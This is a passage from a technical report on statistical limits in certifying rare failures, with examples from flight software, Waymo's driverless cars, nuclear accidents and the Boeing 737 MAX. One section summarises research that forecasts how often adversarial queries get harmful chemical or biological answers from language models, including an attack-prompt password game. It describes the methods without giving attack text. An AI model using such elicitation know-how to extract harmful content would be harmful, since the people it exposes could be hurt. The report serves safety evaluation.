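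The estimate therefore relies on independence to go beyond the test data, and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can verify that assumption by testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence would imply a joint failure about once in ten billion hours, but the true rate might be once in ten million. A test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8% chance of revealing even one joint failure. The assumption has held up poorly where experimenters could check it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are hard for every team.

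Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing to meet their requirement, and a system with one input a month would need 16 days. They set such systems aside because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second, and because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. The exception matters more for software that developers can run in simulation at many times normal speed, although simulated trials count only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

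Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian approach, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the tester starts in almost complete ignorance, then after any period without failure there is a 50:50 chance of another failure-free period of the same length. The tester would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, so they also consider a tester who runs a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million more. In their example, the tester must have given it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test added only four percentage points.

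The tester therefore needs other grounds for confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini consider several. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the tester had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes out of ten, there is about an 8% chance that the next project fails. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough in their judgement. They attribute the problem to a shortage of evidence and don't expect better mathematics to solve it.

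Engineers may well have built systems that fail less than once in a billion hours, but they could learn this only from a very long period of use. The argument is convincing for a tester who has only test results, and the arithmetic has not changed since 1993. It is weaker on how strong a prior belief a tester can justify, because this depends on the system and its developers.

### What a prior belief can add

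An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete *prior*, which is a probability for every possible failure rate before testing starts. Few assessors have beliefs that detailed, and when a test shows no failures, the details they invent can determine the answer. Since about 2011, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini (who co-wrote the 1993 paper) and others have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

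Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to driverless vehicles. Their assessor provides an engineering goal ε for the rate of fatal events per mile, a probability θ that the vehicle already meets the goal, and a floor below which no vehicle's rate could fall, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Suppose the vehicle then drives n miles without a death, and the assessor wants to claim that its rate is at most p. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, and all the rest just above p, where an unacceptable vehicle is hardest to detect. Bayes' theorem gives

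confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, gives the death rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013 as 1.09 per 100 million miles. With this rate as p, the zero-failure bound is 275 million miles. If the assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, the formula gives 69 million miles without a death as enough for 95% confidence, a quarter of the distance.

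The saving depends heavily on θ. An assessor who is 50% sure needs 273 million miles, almost the same as the zero-failure figure of 275 million, while one who is 95% sure needs none. (This 95% is a Bayesian probability, unlike the 95% in the zero-failure bound.) A vehicle as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing the shorter test of 69 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for 275 million.

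The prior therefore has to supply most of the evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop. The assessor would ask what fraction of similar subsystems, verified in the same way, later proved free of safety faults. This is reasonable in principle, but Littlewood and Strigini's earlier objection applies. By their formula, an assessor with no other information would need eight successes out of eight to be 90% sure of the ninth. Showing by driving alone that just one earlier vehicle was 100 times safer than a human driver would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

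A death during testing would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, if the vehicle's true rate is assumed to be no lower than one fatal event in 10^15 miles, an illustrative floor from the paper. Under the zero-failure approach, one death raises it only from 275 million to 435 million. The increase is larger here because, after a death, the least favourable prior puts the rate of a vehicle that meets its goal right at the floor, where a death is almost impossible. With a floor of zero, no number of miles would be enough. The assessor therefore also has to justify the choice of floor, which has little effect on the requirement if no one dies during testing.

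Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that this kind of conservatism is "relative, not absolute". A prior that is cautious for one claim, such as a limit on the failure rate, may not be cautious for another, such as the chance of surviving the next million demands. They also cite work showing that slight dependence between trials can greatly affect the result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that each mile a fleet drives is independent of the one before. Oddly, some failures can then allow confidence to eventually approach certainty, presumably because isolated failures suggest that the successes weren't just one long lucky streak.

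I think the fair conclusion is that conservative Bayesian inference doesn't refute the 1993 argument so much as put a price on it.

### How far a driverless vehicle has to drive

Driving 275 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than the human one. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, which is the smallest of RAND's figures for deaths. Kalra and Paddock found that other claims require far more driving.

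| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

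A vehicle that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the 11-billion-mile test. The report also gives 5 billion miles for the same claim, but at that distance the vehicle would have only a 50% chance of passing. For a vehicle that is 5% safer, an 80% chance of passing requires 215 billion miles. Smaller improvements take longer to demonstrate because the two rates being compared are closer together.

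Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", at least before release. Injuries and ordinary crashes require fewer miles of testing, and one company has now exceeded most of those mileages.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The published rates and differences imply roughly the following counts.

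| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

The result for injuries is strong. The human figure is adjusted upward because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, but without that adjustment Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The benchmark also accounts for where in each city the cars drive. The improvement is uneven, with 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

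The result for serious injuries and deaths combined is based on only three crashes, but the 95% interval for a count of three extends to about nine, which is still far below 58. The figures for single cities are less informative. Waymo reports 100% fewer such crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

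Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. By RAND's numbers, 271 million miles is also too few. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the national rate, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the zero-failure bound. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways, while Waymo's analysis covers surface streets.

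Waymo may soon have driven enough miles for this comparison. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed at most two deaths would have nearly a 90% chance of showing that its rate is lower. According to Waymo (2026), its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace they would reach 580 million miles about a year and a half after June 2026. RAND's figure of billions of miles applies to modest improvements, and demonstrating a large improvement takes far fewer.

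Waymo gathered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and putting its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the crashes that human drivers have, but they can't cover fatal crashes that only a computer would cause.

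All these figures combine many software releases. That is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, which is Waymo's stated aim. For certifying the current version, however, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use that same version. A release used for three months would cover about 50 million miles. If there were no deaths, the zero-failure bound would show only that its death rate is at most about five times the human rate. The miles also may not be fully independent, since a faulty update could reach the whole fleet at once.

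Waymo's record provides very little evidence about the rate of crashes that kill many people. Suppose that none of the 271 million miles included a crash with 20 or more deaths. The zero-failure bound would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 1.1 such crashes per 100 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, that limit would still allow a little over two a year. Nobody believes the rate is anywhere near that high, but that belief comes from what people know about cars and traffic, not from the absence of such crashes in the data.

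## Estimating failures worse than any yet seen

The driverless vehicle may pass too close to another car on hundreds of trips for every trip on which it hits one. If near-misses and crashes lie on one continuous scale, the near-misses can help estimate how often crashes will happen, even if no crash occurs during testing. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with this kind of extrapolation. Hydrologists use it for floods, and insurers use it for very large claims.

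### From near-misses to crashes

An engineer first picks a high threshold and keeps only the observations beyond it. The amount by which an observation passes the threshold is its *exceedance*. In the 1970s Pickands, and separately Balkema and de Haan, proved that for a large class of distributions the exceedances approach one family of curves as the threshold rises. The theorem lets an analyst study the tail, as Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out, without worrying much about the rest of the distribution. The family is the generalised Pareto distribution:

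chance that an exceedance is larger than w ≈ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The number σ sets the scale, and the *shape parameter* ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum exceedance of σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−w/σ), so each further unit cuts the probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail is *heavy*. It follows a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ, so doubling a large exceedance divides its probability by about 2^α. When ξ is 1 or more, the average exceedance is infinite.

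Traffic engineers apply extreme value theory to the gap in seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, where a gap of zero is a collision. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, measured these gaps at 12 intersections with traffic lights and estimated crash rates from the gaps alone. At seven of the intersections, the estimate fell within the range derived from crash records. The estimates were imprecise because the observation periods were short.

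The driverless vehicle example shows where the imprecision comes from. Suppose 10,000 trips include no crashes but 200 near-misses, in which the gap falls below 1.5 seconds by an average of 0.3 seconds. A crash, where the gap is zero, is then an exceedance of 1.5 seconds. The table gives the probability of a crash for five shapes, with σ adjusted so that each matches the observed average.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near-miss becomes a crash | Crash probability per trip |
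|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 390,000 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 4,100 |

If −0.1 fits best, the 95% margin of error with 200 near-misses is about ±0.13. The data are therefore consistent with all three middle rows, whose crash probabilities differ by a factor of more than 50. A looser threshold would give more near-misses and a smaller margin of error, but the theorem holds only in the limit of high thresholds and doesn't establish how high the threshold must be.

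The extrapolation also covers only crashes that are more extreme versions of near-misses. The glare fault from the earlier example may produce no near-misses, in which case the 200 observed gaps would contain no evidence of it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

For language models the gap between testing and use is wider still, because people send them billions of queries a day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a direct approach, in which the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write one instead. Across about 1.3 million conversations, its estimates of how often various undesired behaviours would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

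Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's replies are partly random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. This probability measures how close the query comes to causing a failure, much as the gap in seconds does for a near-miss, and it can do so even if no reply in the test was harmful.

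The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each test query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would reach, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert that score back into a probability.

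The straight line corresponds to a shape parameter of zero on the ψ scale. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst in a million about 1 in 15.

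To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others to represent use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

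The comparison method used by Jones and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution, in effect a bell curve, to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determined the shape of the tail. It underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, while the method based on the ten highest scores did so 34% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer too confident. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often a query would exceed a given elicitation probability, the tail method was off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the log-normal fit by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000.

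Over all test sizes, nearly three-quarters of the worst-case forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was still a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the experiments also used the chance that the model gives one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation, instead of the real elicitation probability. A smaller experiment used repeated sampling of real replies. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

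Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they sampled one reply to each, but 74% when they sampled 10,000. Their method estimates elicitation probabilities with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They then used the estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But the second group was only 2.3 times the size of the first, so this barely tested extrapolation.

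*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail has to stay straight out to the scale of use, and the test set has to contain the kinds of query that will score highest in use. When both hold, random variation tends to make a forecast from ten scores too high, which fits the low rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. If a rare kind of query is missing from the test set, the forecast can be far too low. Two models that differ only in how they respond to that kind of query would then usually receive the same forecast, which is black swan blindness as this report uses the term.

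Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Their results may differ from the earlier ones partly because Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, whereas real prompts vary much more.

To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its tail becomes straighter. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error in this game by a factor of about 60, but a gentler version of the method reduced it by a factor of only 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training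 also needs risk scores from samples as large as the deployment being simulated, and they tested it only on kinds of input that the training had included.

### Why heavy tails defeat averages

The harm done by a failure has no obvious upper limit, unlike an elicitation probability, which can't exceed 1. If the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, most of the expected loss can come from events larger than any yet recorded.

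The *Pareto distribution* is the simplest example. Measure losses in units of the smallest one, and let the chance that a loss exceeds x be x^(−α). The density is αx^(−α−1), so when α is above 1 the mean is

∫ x · αx^(−α−1) dx from 1 to ∞ = α/(α − 1).

Losses above K contribute K^(1−α) × α/(α − 1) to the mean, which we get by starting the same integral at K instead of 1. Their share of the mean is therefore K^(1−α).

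The largest of n independent losses falls below K with probability (1 − K^(−α))^n. Setting this to one half gives the median value of the maximum, K ≈ (n/0.693)^(1/α). For α = 1.1 and n = 1,000, this is about 745. The share of the mean above it is 745^(−0.1), or 52%. So in a typical sample of 1,000 losses, about half of the true mean comes from losses larger than any in the sample. The true mean is 1.1/0.1 = 11, but a sample whose largest loss is 745 has an average of around 6.

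Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, uses the term "hidden tail" for the part of the distribution beyond the worst failure yet seen. Its size depends strongly on the tail exponent.

| Exponent α | Share of the mean above the largest of 1,000 losses | Above the largest of 1 million losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.008% |

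Averaging works well with an exponent of 3, but with an exponent of 1.1, reducing the hidden share to 10% would take about 70 billion observations. CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, has the same problem because the hidden part falls entirely within those outcomes. At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and the record's average tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

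### The cost of nuclear accidents

The record of nuclear accidents appears to be of this last kind. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) studied 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 that caused a death or more than $50,000 of damage. The costs followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1.

Sornette and colleagues compared this record with the industry's method, probabilistic safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways an accident could develop and multiply the probabilities along each path. For accidents costing more than $1 billion, the assessment curve they used was too low by a factor of about 100. That curve dates from the 1970s, though they write that later studies basically confirm it. Assessments put the chance of core damage at no more than one in 10,000 per reactor per year,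 which would mean about one such event in the industry's history, but there had been between three and five. They accept that so few events can't support broad conclusions.

They explain the gap with a simple model of an escalating accident. At each stage, the accident has probability β of continuing, and each new portion of damage is Λ times as large as the last. The expected damage from each stage is therefore β × Λ times that of the stage before, and the total is finite only if this product is below 1. The official curve fits β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, whose product is 0.945. The accident record fits 0.95 and 1.10, whose product is 1.045. An error of about 5% in each number is therefore enough to change the expected loss from finite to infinite.

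Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, compiled the list from archives and press reports, and Sornette and colleagues warn that it isn't reliable enough to support policy recommendations. Sornette and colleagues had found the same tail in every period, but Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a larger list of 174 events and found a break around 1980, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The cost of a typical event fell by a factor of about 3.5, while the tail became heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. The 2011 Fukushima accident alone accounted for nearly 60% of all the damage on the larger list.

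The cost of an accident must have some upper limit, and the expected loss depends on where that limit is. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, Wheatley and colleagues estimate that accidents cost an average of about $1.5 billion a year worldwide. If the limit is ten times higher, the estimate rises to about $5.5 billion a year. They found no sign in the data that losses were approaching a maximum, and they note that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

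### Whether anyone can estimate such a tail

Taleb has long argued against trusting estimates of this kind. The rarest events contribute most to the average, and a sample is least likely to contain them. An analyst who fits a curve to the smaller events assumes that it also describes the larger ones, and the data can't confirm that assumption beyond the largest observation.

Even an analyst who knew that losses followed a Pareto distribution would have trouble estimating their mean. The standard error of an exponent α estimated from n losses is about α/√n. With 1,000 losses and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 1.03 to 1.17, which corresponds to a mean between 7 and 32. With 100 losses, the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.32, and the mean could be as low as 4 or infinite.

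One reply comes from Taleb himself. War deaths can't exceed the world's population, and a company can't lose more than it is worth. Taleb and Cirillo point out that any quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean, however wild its record looks. If L is the smallest loss considered and H the largest possible, they replace each loss Y with

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

For losses far below H, Z is almost the same as Y, but as Y approaches H, Z grows without bound. The analyst can therefore fit an ordinary power law to the Z values, then reverse the transformation to get a finite mean for the real losses. Taleb and Cirillo call this the *shadow mean* because it isn't visible in the data. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemic deaths, with the world population of 7.7 billion as the limit.

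For an exponent α below 1, the mean loss grows more slowly than the cap H, roughly as H^(1−α). With an exponent of 0.7 and a simple cut-off at 10,000 times the smallest loss, the mean is 35 times the smallest loss. Raising the cap tenfold only about doubles the mean, to 71. Changing the exponent to 0.6 or 0.8, the margin that Sornette and colleagues reported, gives 58 or 21 with the original cap. By contrast, the distribution-free methods discussed earlier need about ten times as many tests when the cap is ten times higher, because they don't assume, as the power law does, how unlikely losses near the cap are.

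This answers the objection that the mean is infinite, and it gives usable estimates when the cap is a physical fact and the exponent is well known. It doesn't answer Taleb's more basic objection, since the analyst must still assume that the power law continues from the largest observed loss to somewhere near the cap. For nuclear power, that assumption covers everything between Fukushima and the loss of a major city. Even for smaller losses, estimates by Wheatley and colleagues vary widely. They put the annual cost that the industry would exceed in one year out of 100 at $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the accident rate and on how they model the largest events.

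### When the worst failures have a different cause

Didier Sornette, a co-author of both nuclear studies, has argued that power laws can underestimate the risk of extreme events. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he uses the name *dragon kings* for extreme events that come from a different mechanism than smaller events and are larger or more frequent than those would suggest. If he is right about a given system, a curve fitted to its moderate failures cannot reliably estimate the risk of its worst ones, however many moderate failures there are.

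His clearest example is a piece of composite material under constant stress. Tiny cracks form and give off sounds whose energies follow a power law. Then a single crack runs through the whole piece and releases many times more energy than the largest earlier event. More measurements of small cracks would make the estimate of the power law more precise, but they would not show that the piece was about to break.

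Assuming that daily losses are independent can make extreme financial losses seem much rarer than they are. The Nasdaq index fell 10% in one day about once every four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and would happen about once in four million years. But markets have fallen by this much several times in recent decades, because a crash makes further losses more likely. A good record of single days wouldn't correct the mistaken assumption of independence.

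The evidence for dragon kings among nuclear accidents is weaker. Wheatley and colleagues ranked accidents by the radiation released, on a logarithmic scale. The four largest formed a cluster well above the line through the others, and a model with a separate group for them fitted better, with a p-value of 0.04. But this result rests on only 15 accidents, and one of the four is Three Mile Island, which Sornette, Maillart and Kröger had left out of their count of large releases because little radioactive gas or iodine escaped. For financial damage the p-values were around 0.1, and Wheatley and colleagues kept a power law for the largest losses, though in one version they gave it a heavier tail. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), researchers also still dispute whether dragon kings exist among earthquakes.

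A certificate can fail in this way even if true dragon kings are uncommon. The rare kind of prompt in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments has the same effect on a forecast, and so would the vehicle's glare fault. Sornette is fairly hopeful, because a separate mechanism may produce its own warning signs, such as the changes that precede a rupture. An engineer has to understand the mechanism to use these signs, and fitting a curve to the sizes of past events doesn't provide that understanding.

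### How likely an unseen kind of failure is

Test results do contain some information about failure modes that haven't appeared yet. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to extract it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next test will reveal a new failure mode is

(number of modes seen exactly once) / n,

where n is the number of tests.

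Suppose the vehicle's 10,000 trips include 20 failures. Nine are scraped kerbs, five are needless emergency stops, two are missed turnings, and the other four are each of a different kind. Four kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next trip fails in a new way is about 4 in 10,000. The chance that it fails at all is about 20 in 10,000, so roughly one in five future failures should be of a kind nobody has seen.

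This works because, when the trips are independent draws from the operating distribution, each of the 10,000 is equally likely to have come last. A trip in that position would have revealed a new mode only if no other trip had shown the same one. That is true of exactly four trips, so the estimated chance that a trip reveals a new mode is 4 in 10,000. If mode i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of the estimate with n trips is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all modes. This is exactly the average chance that a trip reveals a new mode after n − 1 earlier trips. The argument fails, and the estimate is biased, when the choice of tests depends on earlier results.

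Unlike extreme value theory, the estimate needs no assumption about the shape of a tail, but it depends on how engineers sort failures into modes. Treating all 20 failures as different modes would raise the estimate to 20 in 10,000, and grouping them all into one mode would lower it to zero. The estimate is also zero after a campaign with no failures, and in that case the zero-failure bound is more informative.

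The estimate gives the combined probability of the unseen failure modes but not their severity. If each is as minor as a scraped kerb that costs $500, together they add about 20 cents to the expected loss per trip. If they include the glare fault, that fault alone adds $1,000 per trip, although it accounts for only 1/400 of the estimated probability of 4 in 10,000.

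## Failures outside the tested conditions or the model

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the analysis contains no serious mistake. Anyone claiming a very low failure probability therefore has to consider how likely the analysis is to be wrong.

### The chance that the analysis is flawed

A calculated risk is really the probability of a disaster if the calculation is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). The total risk also includes the case in which it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, then

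P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion and looks very solid, so that a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks a disaster would be unlikely even then, and gives that another 1 in 1,000. The total is

(10^−9 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10^−6,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the analysis had been wrong. For a calculated risk of 1 in 100, the same two guesses would change the total by only about a tenth of one per cent, so the argument matters mainly for very small risks.

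A billion simulated trips without a failure give a zero-failure bound of 3 in a billion on the failure rate per trip, provided the simulator is accurate. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out a weakness that would make the vehicle fail on one real trip in 1,000, the risk per trip is about one in a million, and another trillion simulated trips would not reduce it.

Some published risk estimates are far lower than any argument can support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist's spoken estimate that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had a chance below 10^−40 of causing a black-hole disaster. A reader can accept the physics without believing that the chance of a mistake in it is anywhere near that small.

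### Where the other two numbers come from

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that accurate values for both extra numbers are mostly out of reach, but they offer some evidence about the chance of a flaw. Journals in the biomedical database MEDLINE retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would have been between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a lower limit and call their own figure of 1 in 1,000 optimistic.

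They also say that an analysis is sound if its background theory and its model of the particular case are adequate and its calculations are correct. If each of these three parts had a 1% chance of failing, the analysis would have about a 3% chance of being flawed. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, they use hospital records, in which 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. They suggest that one slip per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable figure for risk analysts. At that rate, an analysis with 100 simple calculations would have almost a 10% chance of containing at least one slip before anyone checked it.

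None of this evidence is about safety certificates, and a flaw in a drug trial may be unrelated to how often engineers miss a hazard. But the conclusion doesn't depend on exact values. The table shows the total risk when the calculated risk is one in a billion.

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
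| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Only the last row is close to the calculated figure, and it requires a reader to be nearly certain that the system is safe even without the analysis. That confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a long record of similar systems. The chance of disaster given a flaw is the less reliable of the two guesses, because it depends on everything an assessor would believe after discarding the analysis.

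Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative estimate is higher. They are replying to another objection, that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate, and they agree that this is true in general.

A second analysis can help if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million, and the total risk falls to about 2 in a billion. But separate analyses may not be independent. Separately written programs turned out to fail together far more often than independence predicts, and two teams of analysts who learned from the same textbooks may also make the same mistake.

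*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public decisions, defends rough numbers because a decision-maker often has to choose, and doing nothing is also a choice. That argument supports using such numbers to decide whether to run a collider, but it is a poor reason to put one on a certificate, since a regulator can always decline to certify a figure. The formula is more useful as a limit on what an analysis can support. Anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion should be able to explain why the second term is smaller than that.

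### An assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much can depend on one assumption. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor gave too high a reading for the angle at which the wings met the air, and a flight-control function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

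Aircraft engineers sort possible failures by severity, and each class has its own limit on probability. The limit is about one in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure and about one in 100,000 for a "major" one. Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed pilots would quickly notice the movement, pull back on the control column, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the motor moving the tailplane. With that classification, Boeing could let MCAS rely on a single sensor.

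If MCAS had malfunctioned at the highest rate allowed for a major failure, crews would have had to recover from all but one in 10,000 malfunctions to keep crashes below one per billion flight hours.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had checked its assumption in simulator trials that reproduced how MCAS would move the tailplane, but not the sensor fault that would cause this in flight. In the accidents, that fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots therefore had several problems to diagnose at once, rather than the single one in the trials.

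Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong even though they followed industry guidelines. They also found that the trials had never covered the full 2.5 degrees of tailplane movement that MCAS could command, up from a limit of 0.6 degrees in an earlier version of the design.

Boeing had some of the missing information. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing's own analysis had shown that it could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The aircraft kept flying until after the second crash, although the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, had estimated after the first that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That estimate, which the committee also described, already assumed that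 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.

In Ord and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of the model, because correct arithmetic and sound aerodynamics could not make up for wrong assumptions about what pilots would face. More simulator sessions of the same kind would have supported the same classification. This case does not show how often such assumptions are wrong. Finding out would require examining the assumptions behind many hazard classifications, including those for aircraft that have never crashed.

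### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's favourable crash statistics cover surface streets and provided little evidence about a situation its cars encountered on freeways.

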